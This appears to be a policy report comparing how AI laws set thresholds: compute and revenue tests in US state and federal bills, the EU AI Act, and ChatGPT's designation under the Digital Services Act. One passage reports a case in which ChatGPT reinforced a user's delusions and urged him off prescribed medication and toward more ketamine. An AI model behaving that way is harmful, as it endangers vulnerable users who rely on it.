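California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the California law has applied since January 2026 and requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

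New York has already opened registration for large developers. This should reduce the "null compliance" that Bommasani and colleagues described, since outsiders can check whether a silent company is on the list of registered firms. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

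California's compute test excludes large firms that only use AI, and its revenue test exempts small laboratories and universities from the heaviest duties. But a developer may spend billions of dollars on a frontier model before it sells anything, and the revenue test doesn't count that spending.

Federal politicians have tried to displace these laws in several ways. In an order of 11 December 2025, the White House told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered inconsistent with federal policy, and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* describes a later House draft that would limit state regulation of how companies develop models but leave states free to regulate how people use them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan,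 2026) reports that Senate negotiators worked on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties sponsored. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as this clause's targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the companies that deploy AI.

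None of this had displaced the state laws by late November 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. The figures in the July bill may therefore change. For now, a large developer has to prepare for all three state laws while Congress considers replacing their central duties.

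### How compute thresholds age

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and two exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>, according to estimates cited by Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Their own forecasts for the end of 2028 are much higher:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
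| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise from year to year. An agency that hired enough staff for one year's models would have too few the next.

To make these forecasts, Kumar and Manning first projected the total computing power that companies will use for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allocated 40% of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

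The growth rate is a weakness in the forecast because it is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the weights are subjective. The number of models is only a rough guide to a regulator's workload. Their count includes models that developers may never offer in the EU and image generators that the AI Act may not cover, but it excludes companies that modify another developer's model and may take on duties themselves.

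The total has probably risen a good deal since April 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the following months. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so an official count should eventually replace such estimates.

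The dispute over the EU threshold dates back to at least mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, proposed a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on the grounds that the current one covers less capable models than legislators intended.

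Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> would roughly halve the number of models covered at the end of 2028. But they also cite an estimate that the compute used in the average training run has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only 17 to 20 months of growth, and the Commission would soon face the same decision again.

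One argument against raising the threshold at all is that a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP doesn't become less capable when a competitor trains a larger one. If the model could help someone build a weapon when the law first covered it, it probably still can, unless defences have improved since. Raising the threshold makes more sense if the aim is to concentrate limited staff on the newest models, whose dangers nobody has yet had time to discover.

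Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. It doesn't specify whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers can afford to exceed it.

The EU's experience so far suggests that a power to update a threshold may not lead to prompt updates. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reported that the Commission's research arm published six studies in October 2025, including one on compute thresholds. The internal note of February 2026 listed a review of the threshold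 among the year's priorities. In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and the official text of 27 July 2026 kept the figure at 10<sup>25</sup>.

The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years. If training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will be 16 to 25 times as large after two years. The bill lets the responsible official raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from a sudden expansion of the rules, but if better algorithms made dangerous capabilities possible with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, only Congress could extend the Act to the models that had them.

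A threshold could instead rise automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning examine a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a rule, but developers would find it less predictable because coverage would depend on the size of competitors' training runs, which is often secret.

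### Regulating companies instead of models

Another response to ageing compute figures is to base the heavier duties on the developer's size. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does this with three tiers:

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Transparency reports on new models, incident reports |
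| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The best argument for this design is that many of the duties concern the company as a whole. A safety framework under the bill covers how a developer protects its models from theft, responds to incidents and decides whether to use a model internally. A company makes these arrangements for all its models together, and its duties shouldn't lapse or start again with each release. Spending also reflects work that isn't counted in any single model's training compute, including experiments and unreleased models.

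Spending also has the advantage of usually coming before revenue. A start-up that has spent $1 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would be a large developer under the bill but fall far below New York's revenue threshold. The bill also counts affiliated companies together, so a developer can't avoid a tier by dividing its spending among subsidiaries.

The timing would be tighter than in South Korea. Developers would check their status on the first day of each month, and once the Act had been in force for a year, a developer that had just become large would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The wait for the monthly check and the 90 days would add up to about four months at most. A service whose users doubled every six months would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in that time.

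Bommasani and colleagues' warning about company size still partly applies. The compute test addresses their concern about large manufacturers that are only trying out AI, since the bill would cover these firms only if they trained a frontier model. Their concern about small developers with influential models remains, because a company that reached frontier capability with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be outside the bill no matter how much it spent. A laboratory that spent $2 billion but had no revenue would remain in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both spending and revenue.

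*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, rejects size and compute as triggers. It argues that compute is a poor indicator of how a model is used, that a threshold suited to language models may miss a powerful vision model, and that a little fine-tuning can change a model's effects while adding hardly any compute. ITIF also wants South Korea to drop its revenue and user tests for foreign companies. It thinks oversight should depend on whether a system is "high-impact", which Korean law defines as potentially having a significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights.

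ITIF is right that none of these numbers measures risk, but how much this matters depends on the duty they trigger. If the Korean user test wrongly covers a harmless service, the company has to appoint a representative, which costs little. Wrongly requiring a company to pay for continuing independent assessment would cost much more. ITIF's complaint that the representative rule singles out foreign firms is also weaker than it appears, since regulators can already reach a company that has an office in Korea.

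ITIF proposes replacing compute thresholds with post-release testing by South Korea's AI safety institute, which would also track failures and publish its findings. This would produce better evidence about real use than any threshold could. But the institute would still have to choose which systems to test first, and user numbers are an obvious way to do that. It would also need data from companies, yet ITIF wants to limit the ministry's data demands to what is strictly necessary to verify compliance. Testing after release also comes too late for a model whose files anyone can download.

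Company thresholds in the US also do little about the risk from wide use. A firm that builds a companion app on someone else's open model has not trained a frontier model, so the FRONTIER Act would not cover it even if the app had 200 million users. China's Measures would cover a similar app in China from launch. In the EU, the AI Act leaves the number of end users to the Commission's judgment, although the Digital Services Act sets a fixed user threshold.

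## How the EU's user threshold worked on ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. ChatGPT is the first standalone AI service that the Commission supervises directly under the Act (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*). It had probably passed the Act's threshold of 45 million users in April 2025, but the stricter duties do not apply until January 2027. Infrequent reporting caused part of this delay, and the Commission spent another ten months deciding how to treat a chatbot under a law written for other services.

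### From a user count to legal duties

The threshold is measured in average monthly active recipients, which roughly means users. Article 24 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires online platforms and search engines to publish this number at least every six months, averaged over the previous six months. The Commission or the national regulator can also ask a company for an up-to-date figure at any time, and ask it to explain how it calculated the figure.

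Companies publish the number on their own websites. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), the Commission encourages them to send it the number as well, but they only have to do so if asked. The system therefore relies on an official checking the websites of companies approaching 45 million users.

A service that crosses the threshold takes on stricter duties only if the Commission designates it. Under Article 33, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, the Commission must consult the member state where the company is based before designating the service. It can rely on the company's published number, data it has requested or any other information, so a company cannot avoid designation by publishing nothing. If the Commission uses anything other than the published number, the company has 10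 working days to respond. The stricter duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company of its decision.

The Act sets no deadline for the decision itself. A company knows exactly how many users expose it to stricter duties, but neither it nor the public can predict when those duties will start.

If a service stays below the threshold for a full year, the Commission must remove it from the stricter tier. The adult site Stripchat left the tier this way in 2025.

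Only online platforms and online search engines have to publish user numbers. An online platform stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, as a social network does. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. A chatbot that answers only from its training data and keeps conversations private does not clearly fit either definition. Its provider could reach 100 million people in Europe without publishing a figure, and Article 24 lets the Commission request figures only from platforms and search engines. The Commission therefore cannot use these rules to monitor a new kind of service until someone classifies it as one of the two.

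The classification also determines who counts as a user. A platform's users include anyone who sees its content, even without an account, while a search engine's include only people who submit a query and see results. This difference can determine whether a company crosses the threshold. The online fashion shop Zalando reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business but 26.8 million for content from third parties, according to the European Commission's list of designated services. Under the Commission's guidance, marketplaces that also sell their own goods should count every visitor, because people who come for those goods will also see other sellers' goods.

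Companies have some freedom in how they count. They should avoid counting the same person twice where possible, but the Act gives them no right to track people for this purpose. They may leave out bots if they can identify them. The Commission can adopt a binding calculation method, but it had not done so when it issued its guidance in 2023. In its list, the Commission still presents the numbers as the providers' own and reserves judgment on how they calculated them.

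### ChatGPT's growth in Europe

OpenAI publishes the average number of users for ChatGPT search, the features that look up current information on the web. The table shows all five averages it has published. The doubling times assume steady growth between the ends of successive periods. For example, the average grew by a factor of 2.9 in the six months to September 2025. That is about 1.5 doublings, or one every 3.9 months.

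| Six months ending | Published | Average monthly users in the EU | Multiple of the threshold | Doubling time since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | By January 2025 | 11.2 million | 0.2 | n/a |
| March 2025 | April 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 | 2.7 months |
| September 2025 | October 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 | 3.9 months |
| March 2026 | April 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 | 15 months |
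| September 2026 | October 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 | 27 months |

The oldest figure is preserved in a screenshot from January 2025, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* used for comparison. *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe* (Gülen, 2025) reported the second figure that April. The newest is from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which the company updates every six months.

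The first doubling time is the least reliable. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, after most of the first period had passed, so the sharp rise that followed is partly due to the feature being new. The first two periods also overlap by a month.

The 41.3 million figure is an average for October 2024 to March 2025, and a six-month average lags behind a growing service. If the number of users was doubling every 2.7 to 3.9 months, it reached roughly 60 to 70 million in March alone, and February was the first month above the 45 million threshold. By a simple monthly count, the service had probably been over the threshold for two months when OpenAI reported a number just under it in April.

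The figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT without searching the web. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. They argue that every ChatGPT user should count towards the threshold, partly because the software decides when to search. OpenAI has not adopted this view. Its total number of EU users must exceed the published figure by an unknown amount.

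Because the software determines when ChatGPT searches, the published number can rise if more people use ChatGPT or if the same people get more answers that involve a search. OpenAI could also lower the number without losing users by making ChatGPT search less often. There is no sign that it has done so, but a company close to the threshold would have a reason to.

### Twenty months from the threshold to the duties

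The Act's threshold applies to the six-month average, which probably reached 45 million in mid-April 2025, about two weeks after the end of the period OpenAI had just reported on. The next figure appeared six months later. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* dates it to 22 October 2025, although a screenshot was circulating the day before. The Commission designated ChatGPT just over ten months after that.

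The duties begin four months after notification, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* also gives January 2027, while PPC Land (2026) gives the end of December 2026. If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the decision, the four months end on 31 December, so the two dates are practically the same.

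The regulatory lag is therefore between 20 and 21 months: about six until OpenAI published a number above the threshold, ten more until the Commission's decision, and four for compliance. The lag is almost two years if counted from February 2025, when the number of monthly users probably passed 45 million.

The Commission based its decision on a figure that put the overshoot at 3.5, but that figure was already five months old. The average to September 2026 gives 4.1, and if growth continues at the same rate, the overshoot will be about 4.5 when the duties begin. With a lag of 20.5 months and the doubling time of 3.9 months from mid-2025, the overshoot formula would have predicted a factor of 38, or 1.7 billion users, which is several times the population of the EU. The inevitable slowdown in growth limited the overshoot far more than anything the Commission did.

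Most of the overshoot came before OpenAI published the October 2025 figure, by which time the service was already at 2.7 times the threshold. Growth was much slower over the next ten months, so the six-month reporting interval added more to the overshoot than the Commission's assessment did, though the assessment took longer.

During the assessment, however, more than 100 million people a month used the service without the protection of the stricter duties. Microsoft's search engine Bing, with 119 million reported users, has been in the stricter tier since 2023. For most of 2026, the two services were subject to different rules, although they were similar in size and both answered questions from the web.

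The Commission has acted faster in the past. Companies had to publish their first user numbers by 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated 17 platforms and two search engines 67 days later, on 25 April. Google Search was clearly a search engine, and most of the others were clearly platforms. ChatGPT was harder to classify, which probably explains much of the difference between those two months and the ten months in ChatGPT's case.

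### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

When the October 2025 figure appeared, Agence Europe called ChatGPT's inclusion hypothetical because the tool was not strictly a search service. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that large language models could fall under the Act but that officials had to examine them "case-by-case", according to GDN Online. Officials were still working on the question in late April 2026, when OpenAI reported 159 million users (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

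The Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns results in any format. The words "any format" help the case for including ChatGPT because they cover a written answer as well as a list of links. Lorente and Gardhouse also point to a recital in the 2024 AI Act. It describes a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer as one way of providing a search engine.

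Some websites block OpenAI's software, but this matters little because the definition requires a search of all websites only "in principle", and Google's index also covers only a small part of the web.

A harder question is whether ChatGPT is an intermediary service at all. The Act recognises three kinds: services that merely transmit information, services that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and hosting services, which store information at a user's request. It doesn't specify which kind a search engine is. Some legal scholars argue that a chatbot can't be a hosting service because the model writes the answer, whereas a social network's users write the posts.

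Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users also supply information, through prompts and "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that paying users can set up with their own instructions and share. This is persuasive for custom GPTs, which people create to store and reuse, but less so for ordinary prompts, since few people ask a question in order to have it stored, even if they find the saved conversation useful later. But the objection would also apply to Google Search, which doesn't fit neatly into the three kinds either, and the Commission designated it in 2023.

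Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it doesn't search the web. They reason that a trained model stores knowledge from much of the internet and retrieves it to answer questions, so it serves the same purpose as an index. This argument is weaker because a model answering from its training data doesn't search any websites and usually can't trace a statement to its source. The Act's definition of a search engine's active user also refers to "indexed" information. If serving the same purpose were enough, a digital encyclopedia with a question box might qualify too.

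Supporters of designation also appealed to the Act's purpose. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that excluding ChatGPT would put form above function. It cited a December 2025 decision in which the Commission looked past formal categories to identify the "provider" of the social network X. No court has yet ruled on how the definition of a search engine applies to generative AI.

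The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". According to PPC Land's account of the press release, the Commission described it as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web, and concluded that it qualifies as a search engine. The Commission gave ChatGPT only that label, whereas Lorente and Gardhouse had called it a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, because anyone with an account can find and use public custom GPTs, much like posts on a social network.

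That choice may have affected OpenAI's liability. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the platform label would have come with a "safe harbour", a legal protection for companies that host other people's content. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are also hosting services, the two labels may differ less than they appear to.

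The Commission could have settled ChatGPT's classification much earlier. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that they had set out the legal options in a paper three years before the designation, when OpenAI was about to give ChatGPT access to the web. They add that OpenAI and the Commission had both treated ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general rules for search engines since 2024, which is why user numbers were available. If OpenAI had insisted that ChatGPT was not a search engine, it would have had no reason to publish them, and the Commission would have had to resolve the classification before it could see how large the service was.

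Classification may not have taken up the whole ten months. The Commission had not published the text of its decision by 6 November 2026. The United States was also threatening retaliation over the EU's digital rules during this period, and Verfassungsblog warned that the Commission's political role exposes its enforcement to such pressure. There is no direct evidence that this pressure delayed the designation.

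### What the designation requires

OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service by the date the duties begin, then again every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks listed in the Act include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public debate, and harm to public health, minors and users' mental well-being. OpenAI must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, such as changing the design of the service, testing its algorithms or verifying users' ages.

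The company must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't.

Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can use the service's publicly accessible data. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, so it will also have to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements.

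The Digital Services Act requires companies to look for effects on elections, public debate and mental health. These effects become more serious as more people use a service, so the duties address the same problem as the user threshold. The duties in the AI Act's draft code concentrated on advanced capability and are less suited to the risk from wide use.

Verfassungsblog cites estimates that the duties cost a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. Even the lower figure would ruin a small company. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, so a penalty for a breach in January 2027 would be unlikely before the middle of 2028.

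### What remains unclear about the chat function

Stan reads the designation as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not "the part that talks". If this is right, OpenAI would have to examine how ChatGPT selects and cites news articles but might not have to examine a long private conversation in which ChatGPT never searches the web.

Vermeulen and Lemoine read the Commission's powers more broadly, noting that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Act requires a company to assess its service and any "related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. PPC Land reports that the Commission's new investigative powers also extend to related systems. But the Commission has limited a designation to part of an app before, when it designated Snapchat for its social networking features and not for private messages.

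The question matters because some of the most worrying reports concern conversations with ChatGPT. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a New York Times investigation into a man whose delusions ChatGPT reinforced. The chatbot encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and to use more ketamine, and he later said the episode had nearly killed him. Such a case need not involve a search for current information, so even a thorough assessment limited to search could miss it.

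The boundary will be hard to maintain in practice. A single conversation can move from a web search to personal advice and back, and the same model writes all the answers. An auditor who examines how the model summarises medical websites will probably learn something about how it gives medical advice without searching the web. The Commission has good practical reasons to prefer the wider reading, but OpenAI could challenge that reading in court.

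Custom GPTs are another gap. Lorente and Gardhouse think custom GPTs meet the definition of an online platform, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them. If fewer than 45 million people use them, the Commission could not designate them separately.

### Measuring reach without classifying the service

A 2025 study of reach by Röttger and colleagues, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests a way around the classification problem. It counts the users of a model, so it would count people in the same way whether they used the model through a search engine, a companion app or a writing assistant.

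For services with user accounts, the provider would count registered users who send more than a minimum number of requests to a model in a month. For services without accounts, it would count internet addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person may use several. The Digital Services Act counts someone as a user after a single search. The study does not set the minimum but recommends that it be higher than one, so that people who try a chatbot once and never return do not count.

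Users are harder to count when companies offer a model through an API. One program can send millions of requests and one customer can create many access keys, so neither number is a good measure of users. Röttger and colleagues prefer to count API customers. They also want any company that runs an app on the model to report its own users, so that the count includes people who use the model through the app.

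For example, if a tutoring company with 2 million students built its app on another firm's model, the model's developer would report one API customer and the tutoring company would report 2 million users. The authority would add the reports to get 2,000,001, which counts the tutoring company as an extra user but makes no practical difference. Because the authority adds up the reports for each model, the method also works for open models that many companies host independently.

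Röttger and colleagues had further reasons to reject surveys and public measures of popularity, although neither would depend on companies' cooperation. Public measures can't show when a model's EU user count falls back below a threshold, and some are easy to manipulate. Surveys would need large samples in every member state about once a month, and people often don't know which model they use.

This last objection is weaker for laws that regulate services, such as the Digital Services Act. People generally know whether they use ChatGPT, and according to the study, surveys could give reasonable estimates for whole services. A survey in early 2025 could have shown the Commission that ChatGPT was near 45 million users, even if it wasn't precise enough to justify a designation. Surveys are also one of the few ways to estimate how many people use a chatbot whose provider has no duty to report.

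The proposal has two thresholds. A company would start reporting once it had a few thousand users. Röttger and colleagues expect this to cover hundreds of companies. The second threshold, probably in the millions, would apply to a model's total users across all companies, and reaching it would count towards classifying the model as a systemic risk. A company would keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below the lower threshold.

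The lower threshold would miss some users. If 10,000 small apps each had 900 users and the threshold were 1,000, the reports would omit 9 million people. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large companies to serve most users, which would make the omission small, but they acknowledge that little public data exists.

They would deal with this lack of data by starting the reports several months before the Commission sets the exact thresholds. The Commission could then see how many models a threshold of 5 million or 20 million users would cover before choosing a number. Legislators usually fix a threshold first and find out later which companies it covers. Reversing that order would make the thresholds harder to settle in advance, and companies could lobby over them once they knew whether they would be covered.

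The study leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. Outside experts wrote it, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

### Which of ChatGPT's delays the proposal would have shortened

Suppose the monthly reports had existed when ChatGPT search was growing fastest, with the same threshold of 45 million. The proposal would have affected each stage of the delay differently:

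| Stage | Actual length | Likely effect of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month average catches up with the monthly count | About 2 months | Removed |
| OpenAI publishes a figure above the threshold | 6 months | Cut to a few weeks |
| Commission decides | 10 months | No dispute over search engines, but still no deadline |
| OpenAI prepares to comply | 4 months | Unchanged |

The largest certain gain is earlier reporting. OpenAI would have reported the February 2025 count in March, seven months before it actually published a number above the threshold. Counting everyone who used ChatGPT, not only those who searched the web, would have made the date even earlier.

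The Commission could have achieved part of this gain under existing law. The April 2025 figure was 92% of the threshold and almost four times the previous one. The Commission could have begun the legal analysis immediately and asked OpenAI for an updated number a month later. Its public list shows no request to OpenAI before the designation, though the list may not include requests of this kind. If the Commission had started in late April 2025 and taken the same ten months, it could have designated ChatGPT in about February 2026, six months earlier than it did.

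The gain at the decision stage is less certain. Under the AI Act, nobody would have had to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine, but the Commission would have had to weigh the number of users against several other criteria for designation, and OpenAI could have disputed the result. This might have taken about as long as the ten months of argument over the search engine question.

Even with a fast procedure, ChatGPT search would have been far above the threshold when the duties began. If OpenAI had reported in mid-March 2025, the Commission had taken 67 days, as in 2023, and the usual four months had followed, the duties would have begun in late September 2025, 15 months earlier than they actually will. By then, ChatGPT search had an average of 120.4 million users, 2.7 times the threshold. For the duties to begin at 45 million users, the procedure would have had to start at between 9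 and 15 million, close to the first figure OpenAI published.

Counting users of each model instead of each service would create a new difficulty, because OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind ChatGPT and a new model can take over most of the old one's users within days. A model might pass the threshold just before OpenAI retired it, and the Commission would have to start again with its successor. For a chatbot, it would make more sense to have the monthly reports cover the service and require the company to list the models it uses.

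Future cases that resemble ChatGPT should move faster, since the Commission has now established that a chatbot with web search can be a search engine. This precedent doesn't cover a companion app that never searches the web and has no public content. The app's provider would still have no clear duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a user count, however many people used it.

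## Triggers that act on forecasts

A forecast trigger starts a law's procedure when someone expects a company to cross the threshold, so part of the regulatory lag passes before the crossing. If a service doubles every 6 months and the lag is 18 months, it will be 8 times the threshold when regulation takes effect if the procedure starts at the crossing, but only 2 times if it starts 12 months earlier.

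Four existing rules use forecasts:

| Rule | What someone forecasts | Who forecasts | What follows | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model's training compute | Provider | Notice to the European Commission | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU Digital Markets Act, emerging gatekeepers | An entrenched market position | European Commission | A selection from nine duties | None by April 2026 |
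| UK strategic market status | Whether market power will last | Competition and Markets Authority | Designation, then tailored requirements | Google's search service, October 2025 |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Faster AI progress caused by AI | Anthropic | Commitments in its own policy | Declared met in November 2026 |

### Notice before a model is finished

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has exceeded or will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Providers can know this beforehand because they allocate computing power in advance, according to recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

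For example, a cluster that performs 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second reaches the threshold after about 14 days. If the company has scheduled a 17-day run and the two weeks for giving notice started only at the crossing, the notice would be due about 11 days after training finished. Under Article 52, the two weeks can start when the company commits to the schedule, possibly before training begins.

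The forecast is unusually reliable because the company is predicting its own decision. A wrong forecast also does little harm, since a company that abandons the training run has only filed an unnecessary notice. The company submits any argument that the model poses no systemic risk with the notice, so that dispute can also start early.

The word "known" is the weak point, because Article 52 doesn't specify when a plan counts as knowledge. A company that adjusts its training runs as it goes could call every plan provisional until late in training. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, the Commission can still designate a model it discovers even if the company hasn't notified it. The method is also harder to apply to user numbers, because a company chooses how much compute to use but can only guess how many people will sign up.

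### The EU's rule for emerging gatekeepers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022), a competition law separate from the Digital Services Act, puts duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. To qualify, a company must have a significant impact on the EU market and provide an important gateway through one of ten listed "core platform services", such as search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. It must also hold an "entrenched and durable" position, or it must be foreseeable that it will gain one in the near future.

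The law presumes that a company meets these conditions if it is large enough. The company must have annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service must have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. To count as entrenched, the service must have had that many users in each of the last three financial years.

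The three-year test makes this trigger very slow. Once the third year ends, the company has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The duties apply six months after that. The whole process can take nearly four years, and even a service that doubled every two years would nearly quadruple in that time. ChatGPT search first averaged more than 45 million EU users over a full year in 2025. If it counted as a core platform service and met the other tests, the presumption would arise at the end of 2027, and the duties might not apply until November 2028.

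The rule on emerging gatekeepers removes the three-year wait. In the version of the preamble published by the Council of the European Union, legislators justified the rule by the danger that a market tips irreversibly to one company. They named high growth rates and market value as particularly relevant evidence.

The Commission can impose only nine of the full set of gatekeeper duties on an emerging gatekeeper, and only those of the nine needed to stop the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. One of the nine lets users take their data to another service, which for a chatbot could include saved conversations. The list leaves out the ban on favouring one's own products and the duty to share search data with rivals.

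Even so, the rule allows a forecast only of the company's entrenched position. The company must already have a significant impact and provide an important gateway. The lag is also long, at about 18 months, because the Commission aims to finish such an investigation within 12 months and the company then has six months to comply.

The Commission had never used the rule by April 2026, although it was considering it as part of its continuous monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). The nearest case is iPadOS, the operating system for Apple's tablets. LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) explains that iPadOS had too few end users to meet the thresholds when the Commission designated it in April 2024, but the number was close and the Commission expected it to rise. The Commission also found that Apple's position was already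 entrenched, so the forecast only supported an ordinary designation. When the Commission later investigated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, it also asked whether the companies already held a very strong position. Those investigations ended in designation, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026).

### The 2026 review and generative AI

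The Commission had to review the DMA by May 2026 and asked the public about AI in particular. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports more than 450 contributions to the review. Of those who answered on AI, many wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules, and many others wanted to extend the law, for example with a new category for AI models and chatbots. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their affiliates, considered any intervention premature because AI services were new and competition was strong.

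The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the law "does not need to be revised". The Commission did not add generative AI to the list of core platform services, but it promised to monitor AI as a priority and to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, which are already on the list. No company had notified it of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds.

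Some respondents asked for a period shorter than three years because AI platforms change quickly. The Commission kept the three years, reasoning that it could still individually designate a company that did not meet the numerical criteria.

Under the DMA, a chatbot is a virtual assistant if it processes tasks or questions and, on that basis, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". Legislators had products such as Amazon's Alexa in mind. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* cites commentators who think ChatGPT and Claude fall outside the definition because their main purpose is to answer questions directly. That objection weakens as chatbots start to book, buy and browse for their users, since a chatbot that orders a taxi, for example, is providing access to another service.

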